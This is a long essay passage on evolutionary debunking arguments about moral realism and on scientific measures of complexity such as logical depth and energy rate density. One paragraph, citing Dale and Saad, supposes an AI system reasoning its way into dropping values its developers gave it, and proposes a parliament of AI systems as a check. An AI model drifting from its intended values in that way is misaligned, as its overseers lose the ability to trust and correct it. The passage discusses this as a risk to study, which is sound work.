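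Some realists reply that evaluative facts are natural facts of some kind, which animals might well have benefited from detecting. Street thinks this only postpones the problem. To work out which natural facts are the evaluative ones, we have to rely on our existing values, which selection has influenced. If the correct answer is independent of our attitudes, the realist has to explain why evolution would have led us to it.

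Street also considers the possibility that our ability to recognise value is a by-product of some other capacity that selection favoured, as our ability to do astrophysics is. Street then asks whether the evolution of that other capacity was related to truths about value. If it was not, it is a remarkable coincidence that it produced an ability so well suited to detecting them, just as it would be if the human eye had arisen as a by-product of selection for something unrelated to sight. If it was, the original capacity must already have included some ability to recognise value, and the realist has to explain how that ability evolved.

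### Joyce's version

The philosopher Richard Joyce independently developed a similar argument in his 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality*. Street is mainly interested in the content of our values, while Joyce is interested in our capacity to make moral judgements at all. He thinks this capacity is innate and evolved because it helped our ancestors to cooperate. He explains this without assuming that anything was actually right or wrong.

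Joyce compares evolution to a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that you believed this only because someone had slipped you the pill, that would not suggest the belief was false, but you should stop being confident in it until you had checked. Joyce thinks we are in the same position with our moral beliefs. Anyone can check what happened at Waterloo in a history book, but it is not obvious how to check whether cruelty is wrong.

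The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, which summarises a doctoral dissertation, calls these two approaches content debunking and capacity debunking, and considers Joyce's capacity debunking more effective. Differences between societies' moral rules do not count against his argument, but it depends on the claim that selection favoured a moral capacity as such, which biologists and philosophers dispute. If Jesse Prinz is right that children acquire morality through emotions with other uses, selection never favoured such a capacity. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues that Street's and Joyce's evolutionary hypotheses are both open to serious doubt.

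Joyce's conclusion is also narrower than Street's. He thinks that moral claims are about what people must do regardless of what they want, and that these claims lose their justification. Ordinary desires involve no such claim, so they are unaffected. They may even give us reason to keep morality as a useful fiction, because a society without moral beliefs might be an unpleasant place to live. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013), he describes the most promising debunking argument as a modest one that shifts the burden of proof to people who think our moral beliefs are justified.

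### Which values debunking threatens

Street thinks that realism and evolution together would imply that most of our values are mistaken, and she gives up realism to avoid this conclusion. In her view, nothing was valuable before life began. Then some creatures started to value things, and those that valued certain things tended to survive. Broken bones are bad, she holds, because we take them to be bad and this judgement holds up against everything else we value.

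The argument about complexity uses evolution to take authority away from our values and give it to an objective good. Street draws the opposite conclusion from the same evolutionary facts, rejecting objective goods and keeping the values that depend on us. If she is right, complexity is good only so far as it matters to beings who value things. Joyce's view has a similar implication, since he thinks the evolutionary argument undermines demands that are independent of our desires but not the desires themselves.

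Kahane's explanation is that a process can be off track only if there is a truth it could fail to track. The epistemic premise therefore assumes realism, which he calls objectivism. Someone who thinks that value comes from our own deepest concerns has no reason to worry that evolution led those concerns away from the facts about value, because on that view there are no such facts independent of our concerns.

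A mother may love the smell of her baby's head because selection favoured mothers who enjoyed being close to their babies. There is no further question of whether the smell is *really* lovely, and she would gain nothing by trying to stop enjoying it. But if she believed that her baby was objectively more important than every other baby, that belief could be false, and an evolutionary explanation of it should make her less sure.

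Many of our values are more like the enjoyment than the belief. People want to see their friends, eat well and finish the novel they are reading, without thinking that the universe requires it. According to the second premise, all these values lack authority because of their origin, but debunking arguments work only against values that include a claim about what is true independently of us.

Learning where a subjective value came from can sometimes weaken it. A man might lose interest in an expensive watch if he realised that he only wanted it because of an advertisement. Joyce also discusses how debunking might work if moral judgements are not beliefs. Street's own view allows for mistakes, because a person's contempt for outsiders, for example, may conflict with other things he values. But whether someone gives up a value in such cases depends on their other values. The man gives up the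 watch because he dislikes being manipulated or has better uses for the money, while someone who learns that her love of company is an adaptation may be glad to have it.

### Pain

Pain is a good test of whether an evolved origin can discredit a value. The evolutionary explanation for our dislike of pain is about as secure as such explanations get, since animals that avoid injury are more likely to survive. But this explanation doesn't make a toothache any less bad, and a dentist could not justify refusing a patient an anaesthetic on the grounds that her dislike of pain is an adaptation.

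Realists have often cited pain as something that is bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street replies with a dilemma about what pain is. One possible definition is that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it has an urge to avoid or stop it. The urge doesn't require any thought, so a bear can have it. The definition also fits the reports of some patients who, after certain drugs or operations, still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it, and it implies that they are no longer in pain.

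If realists accept this definition, they must admit that pain is bad at least partly because of the sufferer's reaction to it. If they reject it, they must allow that someone could be in pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him like the sensation. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he wants to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. A realist who insists that it does must explain why evolution would have led us to discover this, and so faces the original dilemma again.

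Some philosophers think Street has misunderstood her opponents. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit claim that a sensation someone dislikes is bad for her whatever she or anyone else *believes* about it. They do not claim that a sensation would be bad even if nobody disliked it. A woman who thinks her migraine is a deserved punishment may judge it to be good, but it still hurts, and these realists would say it is still bad for her. This realism is weaker than the kind Street attacks, and her argument about the broken leg does not refute it.

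Both sides therefore accept that pain is bad because of how it feels to the one who has it. Its badness depends on a being's dislike, so it is subjective in the sense that matters to the argument about complexity, but explaining how pain evolved does not make it any less bad. Anyone who wants complexity to override suffering has to argue that complexity matters more, rather than dismiss suffering as an evolutionary illusion.

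### Third factors

Many realists think they can answer Street without claiming that our ancestors detected truths about value. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) understands the challenge as explaining why our evaluative beliefs match the independent truths, assuming that they do. Two things can match without either causing the other, as when two clocks agree because the same person set them both.

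Enoch proposes that survival plays the part of that person. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, the things that help us survive will usually be good too. Selection led our ancestors to value such things, so it would have given us many true beliefs about value, even though goodness had no effect on our ancestors and they had no special ability to detect it. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation.

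Erik Wielenberg, an American philosopher, gives another. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, his third factor is a set of evolved mental faculties, such as reason. These faculties raise fitness and make people capable of believing that they have rights. Many philosophers think that if there are any rights, a creature with these faculties has them. So a creature that believes it has rights is usually correct.

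The obvious objection is that both explanations begin with a claim about value. Enoch assumes that survival is good, which selection would have made us think whether or not it was true. This is like relying on a witness's own word that he is honest. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, thinks the debunkers can win this dispute if anyone checking whether a belief is reliable must set that belief aside. Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, also reject replies in which moral facts neither explain nor are explained by our moral beliefs.

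Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that Andrew Moon's version of the reply works only if facts outside a believer's own point of view can affect whether evidence undermines her belief. A reply that depends on such facts would be little comfort to someone who wants to know, from her own point of view, whether to keep trusting her values.

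Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid the objection by considering two cases. If pain is usually bad, then selection has led us to a truth by making us think so. If it isn't, then we are badly mistaken about value, and a realist should accept the sceptical conclusion. Skarsaune argues that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. But someone who doesn't know which case is true may still be worried.

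### Whether we can check our values at all

Katia Vavova, a philosopher at Mount Holyoke College, objects to the rule that we must set aside the beliefs we are checking. Her argument in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* depends on how much the debunker asks us to set aside. If we have to justify all our evaluative beliefs without relying on any of them, we will fail, but we would also fail to justify trusting our senses if we had to ignore everything we had ever seen, heard or touched. Such a rule leads to scepticism about everything, including the fossils and experiments that support the theory of evolution.

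The debunker might claim more specifically that we have positive evidence that our values are mistaken. Vavova replies that we cannot know this without some idea of what the correct values are. To know that the wind has blown a boat off course, we have to know roughly where it was going. If we may assume nothing about what is good, we have no reason to think that selection has led us away from it, and if we may assume that pain is bad and that children matter, selection seems to have led us fairly close. *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* similarly says that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we do have one and can correct ourselves. For example, people who learn that selection favoured loyalty to one's own group can check whether they are being fair to outsiders.

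Debunkers can answer that we sometimes have reason to doubt a belief without knowing what the truth is. A person who learns that his opinion about Napoleon came from a pill should doubt it, even if he doesn't know who won at Waterloo. They can also say that we have better grounds for trusting our senses than our values. When we use our senses to investigate how they evolved, we find that accurate ones helped animals avoid cliffs and predators, but the explanation we find for our values doesn't depend on whether they are true.

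Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that if we can reasonably make some assumptions about what moral truth is like, we may be able to explain how people come to know part of it. The debunker then has to show that these assumptions are unreasonable, and if she could, she might not need to appeal to evolution.

Vavova's objection succeeds against anyone who demands that we start without any values. But allowing us to rely on our own values creates a problem for realists. Charles Darwin wrote that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. An intelligent bee could assume that whatever preserves the hive is good, point out that selection made bees value what preserves the hive, and conclude that its moral beliefs are reliable. We would think it mistaken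 about its brothers, but it would have used the same method as Enoch. Third-factor explanations can show that a set of values is consistent with its own origin, but they are much less helpful in deciding between two sets that are both consistent in this way.

### Moral reflection

William FitzPatrick instead challenges the causal premise. In *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, he describes the debunkers' view that "morally blind" causes shaped our ethical beliefs, so that it would be a coincidence if they were true. He thinks evolution gave humans a general intelligence, which they have learned to use for purposes that played no part in its selection. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many prime numbers because they understand the proof, not because the belief helped our ancestors to reproduce. In the same way, FitzPatrick thinks, people can come to believe that slavery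 is wrong because they understand what makes it wrong. A debunker who says that evolution explains all moral beliefs has assumed that nobody ever believes something is wrong because they understand what makes it wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Street accepts that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But she says that we can only assess some values by relying on others, so if selection contaminated all the values we started with, we are judging contaminated values by other contaminated values. She also answers the comparison with science. Astrophysics extends an ability to find out about physical surroundings, which our ancestors plainly needed to do accurately. Realists still have to say what ability moral reflection extends, and why that ability should have been accurate too.

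Her comparison with contaminated tools is too strong if only some of our values are contaminated. Kahane points out that people's values differ so much between and within societies that evolution is very unlikely to explain all of them directly. He suggests that we may be able to estimate how much evolution has influenced each belief and reduce our confidence accordingly. We might then seriously doubt our hostility to outsiders but have less doubt about a principle that people accepted only after centuries of argument. But the influences on a belief since the Stone Age could also be unrelated to its truth, so centuries of argument don't guarantee that a principle is correct.

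### What a by-product origin changes

Kahane thinks a value is less safe if it is a spandrel than if it is an adaptation. Although selection cannot have bent a value towards fitness and away from the truth if it did not build that value, he regards genetic drift and exaptation as even more random than adaptation where truth is concerned. He compares critics who try to save our values by showing that they are not adaptations to people who defend free will by showing that our choices are random.

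This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a non-adaptive origin is enough to protect a value. But a by-product is not always random. Whether it deserves our trust depends on the capacity that produced it, so we have to examine that capacity. The ability to prove theorems is presumably a by-product, and it is reliable because it uses careful reasoning. The belief that a lucky shirt wins football matches may also be a by-product, of a tendency to see causes where there are only coincidences.

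Street says much the same when she asks what capacity lets us recognise value. Her comparison with the eye is less convincing, because it assumes that recognising value requires a complicated faculty designed for the purpose. If people came to believe in impartiality by reasoning about the sympathy they already felt, they did not need a special faculty. Their reasoning may be as reliable here as elsewhere, and the realist then has to defend the sympathy it started from.

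An evolved origin does almost nothing to discredit a subjective value. If the enjoyment of music is a spandrel (a side effect of other evolved traits) and the love of children is an adaptation, that does not make a concert any less enjoyable, nor does it make a concert more important than a child. Calling a value "a mere side effect" describes its history and gives no reason to stop caring about it, though the phrase may make the value sound trivial.

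### Keeping some values and rejecting others

If realists can answer the debunkers, our evolved beliefs about value may be justified, and the second premise of the argument about complexity loses its main support. If they can't, Street's conclusion threatens the third premise, that complexity is objectively good. The argument needs debunking to discredit the values that compete with complexity without also discrediting belief in complexity's objective value.

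Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made the best-known attempt at selective debunking in 2012. They were trying to solve a problem from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He found it self-evident that a person should pursue her own good, and equally self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. The two principles often conflict, and Sidgwick found no way to choose between them.

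Natural selection easily explains why people believe in pursuing their own good and favouring their relatives, but De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that it doesn't explain the belief in universal benevolence. They conclude that people arrived at this principle by reason, so it keeps its justification while the self-interested and partial principles lose theirs.

Kahane had already criticised this idea in Singer's earlier work. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden. A visitor tells him that his own grass is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in one garden is pointless, so is counting it everywhere. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, extending that concern to everyone does not justify it, and we could just as consistently care about nobody.

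Universal benevolence also doesn't specify what is good for people. Its supporters usually say that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and these beliefs have some of the most obvious evolutionary explanations. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that we know pain is bad from experiencing it, whatever made us able to feel it. That is reasonable, but a parent who is sure that his daughter matters to him in a special way may feel entitled to say something similar.

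Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what might happen if an AI system took such arguments seriously. If developers trained a system to reject prejudice against other species as an evolved bias towards one's own group, it might go on to reject the belief that friends and family are important, because that belief has a similar origin. Dale and Saad think a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, since a mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic, while people can usually correct a delay. They propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different philosophical outlooks, which would act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that persuaded one member would be unlikely to persuade enough of the others for the parliament to act on it.

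Kahane doubts that removing all evolutionary influence from our values would leave us with the principle of universal benevolence. He speculates that we might have to stop treating well-being as a source of reasons, or replace our attitudes to pleasure, pain and death with "an especially elevated form of perfectionism". Perfectionism is the view that the good consists in excellence or achievement rather than in happiness. A supporter of complexity might welcome this, since a rich structure that takes a long time to produce sounds more like an achievement than a pleasure, but an argument that removes our justification for valuing happiness does not supply one for valuing complexity. A taste for complexity may also have evolved, so the debunking argument may undermine it too.

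## What complexity is and how it is measured

Even a good reason for valuing complexity would be of little use without a way to tell which things are complex. Suppose a museum curator can save either a Persian carpet or a hard disk full of weather records from a fire, but not both. If complexity is all that matters, she should save the more complex one, and which one that is depends on how complexity is measured.

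Scientists have proposed dozens of measures of complexity, mostly for purposes unrelated to ethics. Ethicists who value complexity need one that scores rainforests and symphonies high and rubble low. For the value of complexity to be objective, the measure must also not depend on what anyone likes or finds useful.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A computer stores everything as a string of 0s and 1s, including photographs, recordings and genomes. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and others proposed measuring the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops:

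*K*(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program *p* for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

Here *x* is the string and *U* is a standard computer. The number may differ on another computer, but for any two computers the difference never exceeds a fixed amount, because each can run the other's programs using a translation program.

A million zeros have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can print "0" a million times. The results of a million coin tosses usually have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. Nearly all strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

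Random strings therefore have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, which makes the measure useless for ethics. Replacing every letter of a novel with a random one would destroy the novel but increase its Kolmogorov complexity. The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, finds the same fault when the measure is applied to living things. Part of a genome consists of "frozen accidents", features that could just as well have evolved differently, so its information content reflects the number of these accidents rather than how well organised the animal is.

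### Logical depth

Bennett proposed measuring a program's running time instead of its length. In the simplest version, an object's logical depth is the time its shortest program needs to produce it. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the object, just as scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. Its running time represents the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as the result of a long evolution.

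A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them almost immediately. A million random bits are shallow too, because their program is long but only copies out the bits it contains. A million digits of pi also look random, but a short program can calculate them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Calculating them takes longer than copying them, so they may be deeper than either of the other strings.

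Vidal and Delahaye give the first million digits of pi as an example of large logical depth. Bennett says only that the second million digits may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a small, fast program that produces them. Mathematicians have found quick ways to calculate pi, and an ordinary laptop can produce a million digits in about a second. That is more work than printing zeros but very little compared with the evolution of an eye.

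Pi also shows why the simple definition needs improving. The shortest program for its digits may use a slow method, while a slightly longer program uses a fast one. The simple definition would count only the slow method, even though the fast program is almost as good an explanation. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a definition with two parameters:

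An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than time *d* can be compressed by at least *s* bits.

The number *s* indicates how much coincidence a faster explanation would have to leave unexplained. A program that lists the letters of *Hamlet* is fast, but it leaves the repeated names, the grammar and the spelling unexplained. A shorter program could exploit these patterns, so the list is a poor explanation of the play. Bennett compares *s* to a number of coin tosses that all come up tails. With 20 bits of significance, the chance that the object arose by a faster route is less than about one in a million.

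The improved definition allows a mathematical proof of what Bennett calls the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance is unlikely to. His example is a flask of sterile broth. If a single bacterium gets in, the flask will soon be full of bacteria, but without one the broth is extremely unlikely to produce them quickly. Vidal and Delahaye think this reasoning could have refuted the theory of spontaneous generation, which held that complex creatures could appear in a few days from lifeless matter.

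A measure that did not obey this law would give strange results. Bennett considers measuring organisation by how much distant parts of a thing have in common, which works well for the cells of an animal. But smashing a pane of glass instantly creates a vast number of matching edges, so this measure would count the broken glass as highly organised. Logical depth gives the broken glass a low score because a short history is enough to explain it.

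The law limits only how fast depth can grow. Depth can disappear much faster, as it does when bacteria die and decay into carbon dioxide and water. Depth also doesn't add up the way weight does, so a bottle full of bacteria descended from a single cell is hardly deeper than that cell, even though one bacterium is far deeper than none.

Small and worthless things can therefore be very deep. Bennett found the pull-tab from a beer can outside his conference hotel. He thought it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer, because such an object is so unlikely to exist without life and civilisation. When someone asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada, he answered that the palace was "deeper, but maybe not much". An ethics based on depth would have to explain why a piece of litter is not worth almost as much as a palace, though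 a theory about the history of matter would not.

### Energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, measures complexity by the energy that flows through a thing. Stars, animals and societies all need a supply of energy to keep their structure. He divides the energy that passes through a system each second by the system's mass:

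Φₘ = energy per second ÷ mass

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram (10,000 of these units make one watt per kilogram). Chaisson gives average figures of 900 for plants, 40,000 for animals and 500,000 for human society. An average animal therefore uses about 20,000 times as much energy per gram as the Sun.

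Energy rate density has the great advantage that scientists can calculate it for anything from a galaxy to a jet aircraft. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), Chaisson, who invented the measure, withdraws his earlier claim that our galaxy is as complex as a tropical forest, because the galaxy's energy rate density is so low.

Chaisson chose his measure of complexity partly to fit what he already believed. A star releases far more energy than a flower, and he considers any living thing "surely more complicated than any inanimate entity", so he divides the energy by mass. The resulting figures rank living things above stars, but they cannot be independent evidence that this ranking is correct.

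Vidal and Delahaye object that the measure leaves out information and computation. No energy flows through a finished painting, so it scores zero. They also point out that a modern microprocessor has a million times as many transistors as a computer made forty years earlier and can perform a million times as many operations with the same energy. A measure based only on energy reflects neither improvement. If an engineer halved a chip's power consumption without changing its weight or what it could do, its score would fall by half.

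Another problem is deciding what to weigh. For a society, Chaisson counts only people's bodies. On his figures, about seven billion people use 18 trillion watts, or roughly 2,600 watts each. Dividing by a body weight of 50 kilograms gives about 500,000 ergs per second per gram. But suppose each person's share of buildings, roads and machines weighs a hundred tonnes. Including that weight lowers the score to about 250, which is less than a plant's. Chaisson leaves these things out because he is interested in the flow of energy through people, but someone who values cities for their architecture cannot do the same.

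Chaisson accepts that other measures may suit particular kinds of system better, and claims only that no other measure can describe all kinds in the same way. His measure gives a painting a score of zero. That rules the measure out for anyone who thinks works of art are valuable because they are complex, though it may not worry a scientist comparing systems that run on energy.

### Parts, levels and functions

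Biologists often measure complexity by counting. The American biologist Daniel McShea distinguishes the number of kinds of part in an organism from the number of levels at which parts combine into larger wholes. The second number is lowest for a bacterium, which is a single simple cell. The cells of plants and animals are one level higher, because their ancestors formed when one simple cell began living inside another. A many-celled animal is a level above that, and a colony of such animals is higher still.

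These counts are easier to understand than logical depth, but they depend on what we count as a part. A biologist may treat all nerve cells as one kind or divide them into hundreds. Counting genes would avoid this decision, but it would rank bananas and apples above humans, which is hard to accept. Chaisson reports that humans have about 22,300 genes, bananas 37,000 and apples 57,000. Measuring the amount of DNA leads to a similar problem, since a lungfish has about forty times as much as a person.

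Functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak proposed in 2003, measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a particular job. If *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do the job at least as well as a given one, then

*I* = −log₂ *F*

A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 possible settings. If only one opens it, that setting has log₂ 10,000, or about 13, bits of functional information. If the lock is so worn that 100 settings open it, each of them has fewer than 7 bits. Most random strings score close to zero because they do nothing useful, so functional information avoids the main fault of Kolmogorov complexity, which is that it gives random strings high scores.

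The difficulty with functional information is choosing the job. A brick has little functional information as a doorstop, since almost any heavy object would do, but it has more as a replacement for a brick missing from a wall. In biology, survival is an obvious choice. A painting's job might be to please or move people, but then the measure depends on their attitudes and cannot be the basis of an objective value. Bennett avoids measures based on function for a different reason. Books, fossils and dead bodies are plainly complex, though they do nothing by themselves.

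### Five objects compared

The table applies these measures to a grain of salt, a bacterium, a person, an oil painting and a city. Entries from published sources include the writer's name. The others are estimates based on the definitions. The Kolmogorov column ranks the objects by the length of a description that covers every atom, assuming the salt is a perfect crystal.

| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) | Kinds of part; levels of nesting | Functional information |
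|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain of salt | lowest | shallow | 0 | two kinds of atom; no levels | almost none |
| Bacterium | second lowest | deep, from Bennett | over 1,000,000 when dividing quickly, near 0 when dormant | one kind of cell; one level | high for surviving in broth |
| Person | second highest | very deep, from Vidal and Delahaye | 40,000 for animals in general, from Chaisson; about 20,000 for a person's food | hundreds of kinds of cell; three levels | high for staying alive |
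| Painting | middle | deep, from Vidal and Delahaye | 0, from Vidal and Delahaye | perhaps a dozen pigments; no levels | depends on what the painting is for |
| City | highest | deep, from Vidal and Delahaye | 500,000 for human society, counting only people, from Chaisson; about 250 with buildings | thousands of occupations; four levels | high for housing and feeding people |

The measures rank almost everything differently except the salt. The painting is deep but, like the salt, scores zero for energy. A dividing bacterium uses energy faster for its weight than a person does, but has fewer kinds of cell and fewer levels. The city scores far above the person on energy if we count only the weight of its inhabitants, but far below if we include its buildings. The Kolmogorov ranking mostly reflects size and disorder, so a full bathtub would score higher than the lighter person sitting in it.

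Nobody has measured the logical depth of any of these objects. The entries in that column are judgements about which things must have had a long history, and they are too vague for us to tell whether the painting is deeper than the bacterium.

### Measuring depth in practice

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth of every string. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that produces a string, we would have to rule out all the shorter programs. Some of them may run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop.

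Anyone who finds a short program for a string has proved that the string isn't random, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is random. In his 2012 essay, Bennett says that one can prove a deep object is deep, with an enormous amount of computing, but can't prove that a shallow object is shallow. So a person who wants to delete a file of apparent noise can never prove from the file alone that it contains nothing deep. Knowing the file's origin helps, since a record of coin tosses is almost certainly shallow.

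Vidal and Delahaye think approximations will be good enough, as they already are for many uses of Kolmogorov complexity. An ordinary compression program, such as one that makes zip files, gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. The time a computer takes to unpack the file can give a rough estimate of depth. Zenil Chavez used this approach in his doctoral thesis to classify images.

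A compression program detects only the kinds of pattern its designers planned for. It would find none in the digits of pi or in an encrypted copy of a great novel, and so would classify both as shallow noise. Estimates made this way are probably most reliable for images and texts like those people have already studied, and least reliable for unfamiliar things such as extraterrestrial life, which a universal ethics is also meant to cover.

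Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power, because a program's running time depends on the computer. Bennett notes that one machine might need *t*² + 4*t* + 23 steps for what another does in *t*. Such differences hardly matter when comparing a fossil with a grain of salt, but they could reverse the ranking of two things of similar depth.

The choice between a computer that does one thing at a time and one that does many at once matters even more. Bennett said it was partly this choice that determined whether the pull-tab was as complex as the civilisation that made it. A computer that could simulate everyone's activities simultaneously would need little extra time to simulate the rest of civilisation once it had simulated enough to produce the tab, but one that had to simulate them one after another might need far longer. The definition of complexity doesn't specify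 which computer to use when deciding what is valuable.

Before anyone can measure an object's complexity, they also have to describe the object as a string, which means choosing how much detail to include. In the discussion after Bennett's talk, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann said that for short descriptions it was important to specify the level of detail and the language from the start. For example, a canvas painted entirely black is trivial as an image, but as a physical object, with woven cloth and manufactured pigment, it is at least as deep as a pull-tab.

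### Where an object's history begins

Vidal and Delahaye ask where to start when measuring the computation in a human being. We could begin with her birth, the birth of her parents, the origin of life or the origin of the universe, which made her atoms possible. They leave the question open and point out that people who measure things by the solar energy used to make them have the same problem.

The formal definition of logical depth doesn't require choosing a date, because the program starts without any information about the object and has to produce all of it. Logical depth measures the work a computer cannot avoid, not the time that passed. Bennett would not call a billion-year-old rock deep if a computer could quickly simulate how it aged. He contrasts this with thermodynamic depth, which depends on an object's actual history and would give the same rock a high score.

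Logical depth doesn't always match our ideas about effort. A forger's atom-for-atom copy of a Vermeer would have the same logical depth as the original, because depth depends only on the finished object. A person who values the original because Vermeer worked on it for months cares about its actual history, which logical depth does not measure.

For practical decisions, it may be better to start from what we would still have if the object were lost. Bennett defines one object as deep relative to another if every near-shortest program that produces the first from the second is slow. In the museum fire, the curator would therefore compare the carpet and the weather records with everything that will survive. Nobody needs to protect a pull-tab, because a manufacturer could quickly make another from the surviving designs and machines. Vidal and Delahaye similarly suggest that an object is more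 valuable the harder it would be to rebuild. On this view, however, an object's value depends on what else exists as well as on its own structure.

### Physical history as computation

Vidal and Delahaye assume that the many interactions that build a thing amount to a computation. An oak tree's molecules change state according to physical laws, much as a computer changes state according to its instructions, although the tree doesn't read a program or print a result. Vidal and Delahaye extend this idea from living things to the whole evolution of the cosmos.

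Chaisson disagrees, and doubts that the universe is "an information-wired machine obeying a fixed computer program". But logical depth requires only the weaker assumption that a computer could simulate physical processes. A meteorologist can simulate a storm without believing that the storm is a computer. Chance events need not prevent such a simulation. Bennett thinks that if a simulation replaced all the accidents in Earth's history with random-looking numbers from a simple formula, the resulting plants and animals would be about as deep as the real ones.

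The weaker assumption is easier to defend, but it gives less support to an ethics of complexity. Under it, depth measures how long a computer would need to simulate an object's history, and it is hard to see why taking longer to simulate would make an object better. Vidal and Delahaye's stronger assumption lets them describe depth as the work that went into making the object, and many people feel they should not lightly destroy the results of long work. Vidal and Delahaye would still have to explain why the work of blind physical processes deserves the same respect as the work of a painter.

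## Whether life and societies tend to become more complex

Some writers, including Seeker25 and Stewart, believe that life tends to become more complex over time. Vidal and Delahaye's ethics doesn't depend on such a trend, but it should still matter to them in practice, because complexity is easier to perpetuate if it tends to grow than if it tends to decay.

The usual evidence that life becomes more complex is the sequence from single cells to simple animals, fish, mammals and finally humans. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, objects that this is only one line of descent. The line leading to snakes ends with an animal that has lost its ancestors' legs. To find out whether complexity generally increases, biologists need a fair sample of lineages and a fixed standard of complexity. McShea counts kinds of parts, kinds of interactions and levels of nesting, regardless of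 whether they are useful.

### Passive and driven trends

The most complex species alive today is almost certainly more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. But the maximum of any trait that varies tends to rise as a group grows. If a town grows from a hundred people to a million, its tallest resident will probably be taller than before, even if the average height stays the same. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, says that a rising maximum therefore cannot by itself show whether anything is pushing complexity upwards.

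A rising average is better evidence, but the average can also rise when evolution does not favour complexity. In his 1996 book *Full House*, Gould imagined a drunk man staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The man cannot walk through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter, even though he is no more likely to stagger towards it than away from it. Gould thought that life began near a similar limit, because hardly anything simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. Its descendants could become much more complex but hardly any simpler, so their average complexity could rise by chance, even though most living things are still bacteria.

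Suppose eight species start at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. In each period, half the species at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except that those at level 1 stay there instead of moving down. After three periods, three species are at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. The average level has doubled and the maximum has quadrupled, although species above level 1 were always as likely to move down as up.

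McShea calls this kind of trend passive. A trend is driven if lineages increase in complexity more often than they decrease. Most of the reasons biologists have given for expecting more complexity would produce a driven trend. One is that an animal with specialised parts works more efficiently. If the trend is passive, evolution heads for complexity only in the sense that random changes eventually produce more complex organisms, because there is a limit to how simple an organism can be.

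### What the fossils show

McShea describes two tests for telling the two kinds of trend apart. One follows the simplest members of a group as the group becomes more diverse. If they become more complex, the trend is probably driven, but if they stay the same, it could be either kind. *Evolutionary Trends* adds that the minimum complexity can also rise because the simpler branches of the group happened to die out.

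The other test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often complexity went up or down. A driven trend should produce more increases than decreases. The ancestors must not be close to the minimum complexity. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that if they were, their descendants would very likely be more complex under either kind of trend.

McShea applied these tests to backbones. A fish's vertebrae are much alike, while a mammal's differ considerably, so the average vertebrate backbone has become more complex. But the least varied backbones stayed about the same, and McShea found no bias towards increase when he compared ancestors with descendants. This trend therefore seems to have been passive.

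Other groups gave different results. Cisne counted the kinds of leg in non-parasitic aquatic arthropods, which include shrimps and the extinct trilobites. The average and maximum rose for about 250 million years and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a time, which suggests a driven trend. In ammonoids, extinct coil-shelled relatives of squid, the wavy lines on the shell became more intricate during the first half of their history, but average intricacy later fell slightly. The proportion of corals that live in colonies has declined, and vertebrate skulls have tended to lose bones.

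The only count that covered all animals was the number of cell types. Its maximum has risen, but biologists have examined human cells far more closely than those of worms, so they have probably divided human cells into finer types. McShea also suspected that researchers had chosen groups in which they could already see a trend. He concluded in 1996 that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism". In 2023 he named three features for which biologists had measured a trend across the whole history of life (body size, energy rate density and levels of nesting), but such a trend may still be passive.

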